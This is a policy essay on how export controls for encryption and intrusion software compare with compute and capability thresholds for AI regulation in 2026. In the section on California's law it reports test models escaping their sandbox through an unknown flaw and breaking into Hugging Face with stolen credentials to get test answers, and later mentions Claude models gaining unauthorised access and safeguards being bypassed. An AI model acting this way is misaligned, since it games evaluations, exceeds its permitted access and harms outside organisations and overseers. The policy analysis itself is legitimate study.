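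McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expected algorithmic progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research. McCandlish therefore argued that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. IT之家 reports that Anthropic, which called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, has since June recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

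The company disclosed information it had reasons to keep secret, then asked for a rule that would bind it more tightly, so I see little reason to read the proposal as self-serving.

### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for the law not covering the July incident at Hugging Face. Others have blamed the stage of development or the definition of a reportable incident. These explanations are compatible, but only one of them was enough by itself to put the incident outside the law.

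OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke in with stolen credentials. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Nobody was hurt, and only one of the two models had been released to the public at the time.

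Start with the compute line. OpenAI may well have trained one or both models with less than 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 did not apply to them at all. But suppose both were far above it. The company would still have had no duty to report, because the statute's list of critical safety incidents has four entries and the break-in fits none of them:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury
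- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in came close to two of these. The statute's description of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, but the break-in did not cause the required deaths or billion dollars in damage.

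KQED also points to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but I doubt it was decisive. The exclusion applies only to the entry on deception and covers evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking.

OpenAI thought the problem was the stage of development at which the law applies. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The duty to publish a report does begin only at release, but the duty to report incidents is wider. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the state's reporting form to ask whether an incident involved "internal use of a frontier model", which implies that the law also covers unreleased models. Moreover, one of the models in the break-in was already public.

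SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the same 10^26 threshold, plus a minimum training cost of $100 million. But its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would very probably have had to report under that definition, provided its models were large enough. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

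Anthropic's 10^25 threshold alone would not have made the break-in reportable. OpenAI's proposal probably would have, because, as Constantin reports, it covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, even if nobody is hurt. California's own review, which the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also recommends wider incident reporting, along with baseline standards for all AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

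McCandlish's complaint is stronger for future incidents than for this one. Every entry in the list concerns a frontier model, so if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and killed someone, the law would still require no report. Such an incident is plausible. According to the California Assembly paper, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

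### Two numbers overtaken

Limits based on key length and training compute go out of date in similar ways. A 40-bit key, the limit for exported encryption, gave less protection each year because attackers could buy more computing for the same money. Models under the 10^26-operation threshold can be more capable each year because developers need less computing to reach the same capability. Computing power per dollar doubled about every 18 months in the 1990s, while Epoch AI estimates that training requirements halve every eight months.

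At that estimated rate, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations to train at the time of the 2023 order would need about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026, 38 months later, which is well under the EU threshold. The slowest rate in the estimate's range gives 1.5 × 10^25, and the fastest gives 5 × 10^23. The exact figures deserve little weight because they extend the trend beyond the years in which it was measured, but even the slowest rate puts the model far below 10^26.

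It is harder to predict when a training compute threshold will become outdated than it was for a key-length threshold. Searching every 40-bit key takes exactly 2^40 trials, so cryptographers could estimate in 1996 how secure a longer key would be in 20 years. Nobody has an equation for the training compute needed to produce a model that can break into Hugging Face. Regulators learn that figure only after such a model has been trained, and only if its developer publishes it.

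Compute does have one advantage over key length as a test, because developers pay for it, whereas a longer key cost a software firm almost nothing. A developer that stays under a compute threshold gives up some capability, although as of 2026 better methods have been making up much of the loss.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to most of these objections. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. A filter can be crude if a careful examination follows. An error of 30 per cent, or a harmless model caught by mistake, matters little when the consequence is a notification.

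I think this reply answers the complaint that compute thresholds cover too much, but it does much less to answer the complaint that they miss models they should cover. A harmless model above the threshold can be exempted after a later examination, but nobody examines the models below it. A threshold used as a first filter should therefore be low, and 10^26 is high. The American states have combined a high threshold with light duties, which is hard to justify when a wrongly included developer only has to file a short report.

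Anthropic's proposal fits that reasoning. But if the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, lowering the threshold tenfold would keep equally capable models above it for only about 27 months. DeepSeek-V3 was already below 10^25 operations in 2024. The EU can partly remedy this by designating smaller models individually, but only if officials notice them.

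Another option is a threshold that rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But one of the main attractions of compute is that developers can tell whether they are covered, and they would lose that under a moving threshold, because coverage would depend on the size of their rivals' training runs, which rivals keep secret. The rule could also miss efficient models. If one company trained the largest model so far, a rival that had reached the same ability with a twentieth of the compute would not be covered.

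Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers use pretraining loss instead of training compute. Pretraining loss is the prediction error that the scaling laws describe. It measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used, so it reflects gains from more efficient methods as well. Pachocki proposed that each lab commit not to pass successive limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures but warned that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

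McCandlish worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems through many modest experiments rather than one enormous run, and none of these numbers measures that process. Hashim and colleagues reported that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. California's review includes a request for the power to cap it.

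## Function and main purpose as the test for encryption items

Once the 56-bit floor covered nearly everything that encrypts data, American officials needed another way to tell a secure telephone from a printer. They look at both what the encryption does inside a product and what the product is mainly for. For years the rules relied mostly on what the encryption does, which proved too weak a test on its own.

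### The four conditions in 5A002

The core of the main encryption entry is paragraph 5A002.a. It covers an item that meets all of these conditions:

1. Its maker designed or modified it to use "cryptography for data confidentiality".
2. The cryptography is stronger than a stated minimum, which for symmetric encryption means a key longer than 56 bits.
3. The encryption already works, or someone can switch it on without a secure unlocking mechanism.
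4. The item belongs to a listed type.

The software entry, 5D002, applies the same conditions to programs.

*Crypto for data confidentiality*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines its title phrase as any digital cryptography except that used for a short list of functions. The list includes authentication, which means checking that users or devices are who or what they claim to be, and encrypting a password or PIN for that purpose. It also includes digital signatures, checks that nobody has altered the data, and proofs that stop a sender from later denying a message. None of these functions hides the content of a message. Copy protection and encryption that supports entertainment, mass broadcasting or the management of medical records do involve hiding things, but they are also excluded, presumably in part because an eavesdropping agency loses little if it can't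 decrypt a film.

A product can meet the first condition without containing any encryption code. Under older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a program counts as an encryption item even if the operating system or another company's library does the encrypting. A product also counts if it contains encryption that it never uses. In *BIS Implements Wassenaar's Note 4 Amendment* (Export Law Blog, 2017), the export lawyer Clif Burns recalls how hard it was to argue this with software engineers.

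The fourth condition is where the product's own purpose comes in. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* gives examples of each type:

- items with information security as a primary function, such as firewalls and file-encryption tools
- digital communication and networking systems, such as email, messaging and routers
- computers, and other items that mainly store or process information
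- any other product in which encryption serves a secondary function, if a built-in component does the encrypting and the entry would cover that component on its own.

### How printers and games became encryption items

The list of types is fairly new. In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security's text still covered equipment that used digital cryptography above the minimum strength for anything except authentication or digital signatures, with no general test of what the equipment was for. This approach had worked when encryption was a specialist feature. But as manufacturers connected ordinary products to networks, they added encryption to protect the connection, and printers, games and household appliances came within a category meant for secure communications. Officials exempted some types of product individually, including certain smart cards and mobile phones, but manufacturers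 added encryption to new types faster than officials exempted them.

Regulators made their first general fix in October 2008. Products with only "ancillary" cryptography stayed in the category, but makers no longer had to submit them for review or report on them. The Wassenaar states agreed on a fuller fix in December 2009, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added it to American rules as Note 4 in June 2010.

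Note 4 of the *Commerce Control List* released a product from the encryption controls if it met two conditions. Its primary function could not be information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information, and its encryption had to be limited to supporting its primary function. Officials defined the primary function as the "obvious, or main, purpose", which does not exist to support other functions. Their examples of released products included fire alarms, Blu-ray players, inventory software, mining tools and programs for forecasting elections. A released product could still fall under another part of the list, as some cameras do. A refrigerator would not, so it was classified as EAR99, the label for goods that are subject to the export rules but not on the list.

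Officials accepted a less clear test in exchange for a category that much better fit the products they meant to control. An engineer can read a key length from a specification, but reasonable people can disagree about a product's main purpose. Before 2010, however, officials tightened or loosened the category by changing the required encryption strength, which could not distinguish a refrigerator from a military radio if both used 128-bit encryption.

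Note 4 also had an odd gap for products such as a car with a built-in mobile phone. The car's primary function is transport, but the phone's encryption protects conversations unrelated to driving. Under a literal reading of the note, the car failed the second condition, so the whole car remained an encryption item.

In August 2017 the officials replaced the note with the list of covered types. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017), the scope stayed the same except that it no longer included some products with encryption for a secondary function. The car is one of them, because a buyer could get the phone separately as a mass-market product, which the main entry would not cover.

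Burns thought the new text would be harder to explain to clients and mocked the car phone as an example from 1980, though it is more relevant now than he expected because many cars have built-in cellular modems. He suggested the shoe phone from the television comedy *Get Smart* as something the fourth type would actually cover, assuming it used non-standard cryptography. The shoe is mainly for walking, and the encryption supports its secondary function of talking.

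### Four products under the present text

A VPN router is the simplest case. A virtual private network, or VPN, encrypts all traffic between two places, such as a branch office and its headquarters, so the encryption is for confidentiality. It normally uses keys of 128 bits or more and works as soon as the customer sets it up. The bureau lists both routers and VPNs among networking items, so the router falls under 5A002. A plain router can fall outside 5A002 under a separate exclusion for operation and maintenance functions if its only encryption protects the session in which an administrator changes its settings.

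A smartphone meets the first three conditions as well, since it encrypts calls, messages and stored files. It is also a communication device and a handheld computer, so the fourth condition, the test of main purpose, does not exclude it. Phones sold to the general public fall outside 5A002 only because of the separate exemption for mass-market products.

A game console differs at the first condition, because most of its encryption stops people from copying games or supports entertainment, and both functions are on the excluded list. But if the console also has a web browser that can open any secure site, it has strong, usable encryption for confidentiality. The console probably doesn't count as a computer for this purpose, although it is one in the ordinary sense. The bureau says a child's laptop that can reach only one literacy website falls outside the entry, because its main function is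 teaching children to read. That leaves the fourth type. Because the browser serves a secondary function of the console, the result depends on whether the entry would cover the browser on its own. An ordinary mass-market browser would be exempt, as in the bureau's example of an exercise bike with a browser, so the console is not an encryption item. If the maker had built in a specialised encryption module that did not qualify as a mass-market product, the console could become one.

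A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate and sends the readings, encrypted, to a nurses' station. The exclusion for medical records may not cover live readings, so a careful exporter would assume that the first three conditions are met. The monitor is still outside the entry because its main purpose is to observe a patient, and the fourth type does not apply because the encryption supports that purpose. The bureau reasons the same way about a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda. If the manufacturer exports a spare Wi-Fi chip for the monitor, however, the chip may need its own classification. A general-purpose communications chip is covered, but a chip that can communicate only with a particular kind of meter reader may not be.

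In these examples the strength of the encryption makes no difference. The bureau treats a general messaging app as covered and an app for talking to a mechanic about a car repair as not covered, though both could use the same code. The distinction makes sense if the concern is whether a buyer can use the product to keep arbitrary conversations secret. Main purpose is a proxy for that, and it sometimes fails. A game console is mainly for playing games, for example, but players can discuss anything over its chat. In November 2015 Belgium's interior minister, Jan Jambon, complained that conversations on the PlayStation 4 were harder to monitor than those on WhatsApp.

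### Empty slots and locked features

When a rule depends on what a product does, firms can try to avoid it by leaving out the controlled function and letting customers add it later. In the 1990s, some American developers wanted to export programs without encryption but with a slot where foreign customers could plug in strong encryption made abroad. Engineers called this "crypto with a hole". The US government responded by treating the slot itself as something that needed control.

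This had a strange effect on Kerberos, a system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lets users log in securely across a network. Kerberos relied on DES encryption. For the exportable version, called Bones, MIT's engineers removed both the DES code and every instruction that called it, since keeping the calls would have left a hole where encryption could be added. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, restored the calls and added a new implementation of DES to make eBones. The removal therefore delayed foreign users only for as long as one skilled person needed to reverse it.

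The American rules now define an "open cryptographic interface" as a mechanism that lets a customer or another party insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. Whether the manufacturer's help is needed decides many cases. When Microsoft added a standard interface for encryption modules to Windows in 1996, it made the system reject any module that Microsoft had not digitally signed. Outsiders could write modules but needed Microsoft's help to run them, so the government had one American company to deal with. Officials have continued to treat open interfaces more strictly than most encryption. The 2010 rule let firms send most encryption know-how to private buyers in many countries after a review, but excluded know-how for open cryptographic interfaces.

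The second way around the test was to lock the strong encryption, as Netscape and Microsoft did in their international browsers, and sell the customer a key later. This also made commercial sense, because firms could make one product and charge more for extra features. The third condition in 5A002 deals with this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* describes the accepted kind of lock as one that the manufacturer builds and ties to a single unit or a single customer. A licence key based on a serial number or a digitally signed certificate can qualify.

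A firm might export a thousand switches whose only controlled feature is a locked encryption function. If each switch needs its own secure licence key, it is exported as ordinary equipment and becomes an encryption item when its owner activates the function. If one password posted on a forum would unlock all thousand, they are encryption items from the start. The 2017 text excluded equipment whose encryption was not "usable without cryptographic activation", but only the present wording spells out what happens when the activation is insecure. The entry also covers the keys, so sending them separately would not avoid the controls.

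These answers work because a manufacturer has to do something that officials can identify, such as signing a module or issuing a key. They work less well on software that anyone can modify, as eBones shows.

### Intrusion software

The hardest case for a functional definition concerned hacking tools. By 2013 researchers had found commercial spyware, sold by European firms such as Gamma and Hacking Team, on the devices of activists and journalists. In December of that year the Wassenaar states added controls on "intrusion software". They defined it as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures, which also does one of two things:

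- extracts data from the device, or changes data on it
- alters the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The definition of intrusion software excluded debuggers, reverse engineering tools, copy protection and software for tracking lost equipment. The controls applied to systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They did not apply to intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop would not violate them by crossing a border.

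This wording looks careful and does describe spyware, but it also describes much of computer security. A company that hires testers to break into its own network wants them to use tools that evade its antivirus program, take over a process and copy a file, because a real attacker would do the same. Security products often alter how other programs run to monitor them. Defenders who capture malware may write software to communicate with it and find out who controls it.

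In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put the controls into American law. Firms would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would generally have refused one for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

The proposal drew more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Security researchers objected mainly to the part about technology. A researcher who finds a flaw has to explain it to the company that can fix it, often with working code that proves the flaw is real, and that company may be abroad. Under American export rules, explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office can also count as an export. The officials replied that published research would remain exempt. But researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maker has repaired it, so the exemption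 would not have covered the urgent work of getting it repaired. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences.

The controls' defenders had a real problem to solve. Their case gained support in July 2015, during the comment period, when someone broke into Hacking Team and published internal files showing sales to governments with poor human rights records. Italy already applied the 2013 controls but had given the company a general export licence, which it withdrew in 2016. The functional definition covered Hacking Team as intended, but whether the controls restrained the company depended on the officials who issued licences.

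The United States dropped its proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar states. In December 2017 the member states replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which fits an attacker directing malware much better than a defender studying it. They also exempted technology that people exchange when disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack.

The United States followed with a rule published in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It kept the revised definition and added an exception that covers most exports but depends on the customer and the purpose. A firm generally cannot use the exception for government customers in listed countries that concern Washington, or if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without the owner's permission.

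Drafters improved the description of the function, but most of the narrowing came from those two additions. A penetration tester and a spy may run the same program. The difference is whether the computer's owner gave permission, which nobody can tell by inspecting the code.

### AI software for images taken from above

In January 2020 the bureau wrote a functional definition for a type of AI software, and this time drew it very narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of AI model often used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. Geospatial imagery is mostly pictures from satellites and aircraft, and a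 point cloud is a set of measured points that maps a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
2. adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
3. train the network on the examples to detect the object
4. find the object in new images by matching its pattern of rotation.

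An analyst might mark fifty trucks in satellite photographs, along with some sheds that look like trucks. The software rotates the images so that all the trucks face the same way, which helps the neural network learn their shape and not their direction. It then searches a whole province for more trucks.

The rule required all four steps, so a program that left out any one of them fell outside it. A developer could replace the graphical interface with typed commands, or use the common method of training the network on many rotated copies of each truck instead of turning them all one way. The rule also covered only convolutional networks, and in October 2020, nine months after it appeared, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which recognises images without one. The intrusion software definition had covered defenders' tools as well as attackers', whereas this one could miss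 a program that did the same job by a slightly different method.

The officials designed the control to last one year unless they renewed it, while the government sought agreement from the Wassenaar states. They renewed it twice, and any extension beyond the third year required the undersecretary who heads the bureau to find that it served national security or foreign policy, as Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as updated in January 2025, still includes the definition. However, it lists 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99 and shows no later renewal, so the control appears to have lapsed.

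When the rule came out, the law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020), urged machine-learning specialists to comment on the definitions and on whether foreign suppliers already offered such software. The basic criticism is that little in the software depends on where the pictures come from. The steps of marking examples, adjusting them and training a network are the same whether the object is a truck, a tumour or a crack in a circuit board. Handling rotation matters for vehicles seen from above because they can point in any direction, but it is just as useful for cells on a microscope slide.

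The words "specially designed" were supposed to deal with this. Under the general definition in the export rules, software that a firm develops as a general-purpose product is not specially designed for one use. A firm that wrote an image-labelling program for mapping agencies could need a licence to sell it to a foreign forester counting trees. A competitor that developed nearly identical code for pictures of every kind could sell it to a foreign air force without one. In April 2023, three months after the date in the bureau's table, Meta released Segment Anything, a general model that outlines objects in almost any picture. Researchers soon tried it on satellite images.

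## Measured capability as the test for an AI model

A capability test covers any model that can do a stated task at a stated level on a stated evaluation. Suppose a legislature wanted to regulate models that are good at hacking. It could cover any model that takes control of at least 20 of 40 simulated company networks, working from a command line with ten attempts at each. If the law said only "good at hacking", developers could not tell whether it covered their models.

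The encryption entries depend on what a product was built to do and what it is mainly for. That test works badly for a general-purpose language model, which may be very good at breaking into computers even though nobody designed it mainly for that. The controls on intrusion software would probably miss such a model because they apply to tools specially designed for intrusion.

A compute threshold depends on the amount of computation used in training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, but a capability test would have covered any of them that could do the stated task. The drawback of a capability test is that somebody has to design and run an experiment.

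### The classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that adopted a capability test. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have reached the threshold, after consulting other agencies and White House advisers.

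Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The public launch may come after that limited release. The order also directs officials to help defenders such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models, so the label applies to models seen as both dangerous and useful for defense.

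The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. A commentary in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the voluntary part begins too late. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he noted that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label. That is correct, but under the order the label alone does not require a developer to do anything. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that firms that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

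Supporters see the benchmark as an advance on the 2023 order and its compute threshold. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that measuring when a model has become dangerous is a sturdier basis for review. That is true for hacking, but the benchmark measures nothing else. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The 2023 order's biological threshold had partly filled that gap.

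### A letter about two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power by sending Anthropic an is-informed letter covering its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell an individual company that a named export now needs a licence.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's memo *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and access their full hacking ability, which included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the company was apparently Amazon.

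Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. The export rules define a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, so the requirement also covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States (Fortune, 2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026). It turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

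Commerce gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the bureau require a licence when an export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits only in part. Foreign intelligence services would want a model that finds unknown flaws, but the rule concerns particular countries, and the letter also applied to Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds for a worldwide requirement.

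On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Three days later Commerce sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved that model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after working with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the directive was lawful.

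The letter named two controlled products but gave no property for identifying others. A rival with an equally capable model could not tell whether its model would be controlled next, and Anthropic could not tell whether an improved Fable would need a licence. Without a stated category to compare with the harm, no one could judge whether the control was over-inclusive or under-inclusive. Caution still spread to another developer. On the day of the second letter, it announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, although no published letter named those models.

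There is a case for acting this way, because the officials believed they had an urgent problem with a product already on sale, and a definition drafted in a few days might well have been worse than none. Transformer criticises them for having no formal testing process or agreed threshold, so outsiders could not tell a safety decision from hostility towards a company already at odds with the government. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control that other developers could read, using the temporary category that the bureau used in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images.

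### Whether using a model is an export

Before June 2026 the bureau had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule applied only to a model's weights (its trained parameters). Export law does control "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a recipe for a controlled alloy. The letter did not say which controlled items Fable and Mythos helped anyone to make.

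Treating remote access as an export was also new. A customer types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model, and the customer receives the answer but never the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, so long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over such access, which implies that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power.

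For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed export" rule, under which sharing controlled technology with them can count as an export. The rule applies only to a "release" of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, casts doubt on whether answering a question releases any technology, because potential access is not enough under the bureau's 2016 rule.

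The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds that the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a program to something like its source code. This comparison is strong as a reading of the present rules but weaker as an argument about policy, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

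The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that some individual answers are themselves technology. Working attack code might qualify, because technology for developing intrusion software is already controlled. But that theory would justify requiring a licence only for particular answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and on 4 August officials took a larger group of companies through the document. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework itself is not classified, but the government has no plans to publish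 it.

People briefed at the meeting described the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. If that account is complete, the unclassified part is not yet a capability test, and any required level on a specific evaluation must be in the classified part. "State of the art" depends on what rivals have released, and "national security risk" is the conclusion that a test should support.

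During the review, a developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. Officials from several agencies take part, and they reportedly asked companies to submit versions of their models as close to release as possible. Open-weight models are exempt, although officials told companies that they were considering a change, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

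The framework's secrecy most affects companies that were not involved in the discussions. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy that they could not see which models or thresholds the framework covers. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all the models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If it got that access, the threshold would have little effect on who takes part. In September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as unanswered.

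Some critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, think "voluntary" is the wrong word for these reviews. After June, any developer that declines a review knows that Commerce can send a letter instead. That threat is real but less certain than a licensing law, because the letter's legal basis is untested.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a separate accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor also checks it, and a board committee oversees everyone. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

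### The EU's criteria and the developers' own thresholds

The EU's AI Act has a capability test at its centre, although the compute threshold gets most of the attention. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether a model below the compute threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. Besides compute, the annex lists:

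- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how independently the model works, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
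- the number of registered end users.

Only the fourth item measures capability directly. Parameters and data are inputs, like compute, and the last two items concern how many people a failure could affect. Apart from the figure of 10,000, the annex sets no thresholds or weights, so officials must use their judgement, and developers cannot determine from the annex whether a model qualifies. This flexibility lets the Commission designate an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model, and a developer can request reassessment six months after designation.

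The most detailed capability thresholds come from the developers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and stricter controls on misuse to Claude Opus 4. Its threshold at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did.

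Deciding this way reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, and it suits a firm that can adjust its own precautions. A legislature would have more trouble with it, because a developer could dispute for months whether a capability had been ruled out. The firms' thresholds also leave more room for judgement than they appear to, because staff must decide from evaluation scores whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks". Firms can also rewrite the thresholds. The 2025 OpenAI framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

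California's SB 53 requires these documents from large developers but does not set the thresholds itself. Each developer's framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The state learns what each company considers dangerous, but companies can set different thresholds.

### Hard cases

A model's score depends on how testers use it. In 2024 researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bug reports from software projects. It resolved 1.3 per cent of them with a simple method that retrieved relevant files and asked for a fix. It resolved 12.5 per cent when it could work step by step, with commands for searching, editing and running code. Whether the model exceeded a threshold of 10 per cent would therefore have depended on the method.

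The number of attempts matters as much. In the example of the invented rule about 40 networks, a model might have a 5 per cent chance of taking over any network on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Attempts at each network | Chance of taking it over | Networks expected out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 |
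| 10 | 40% | 16 |
| 14 | 51% | 20.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 37 |

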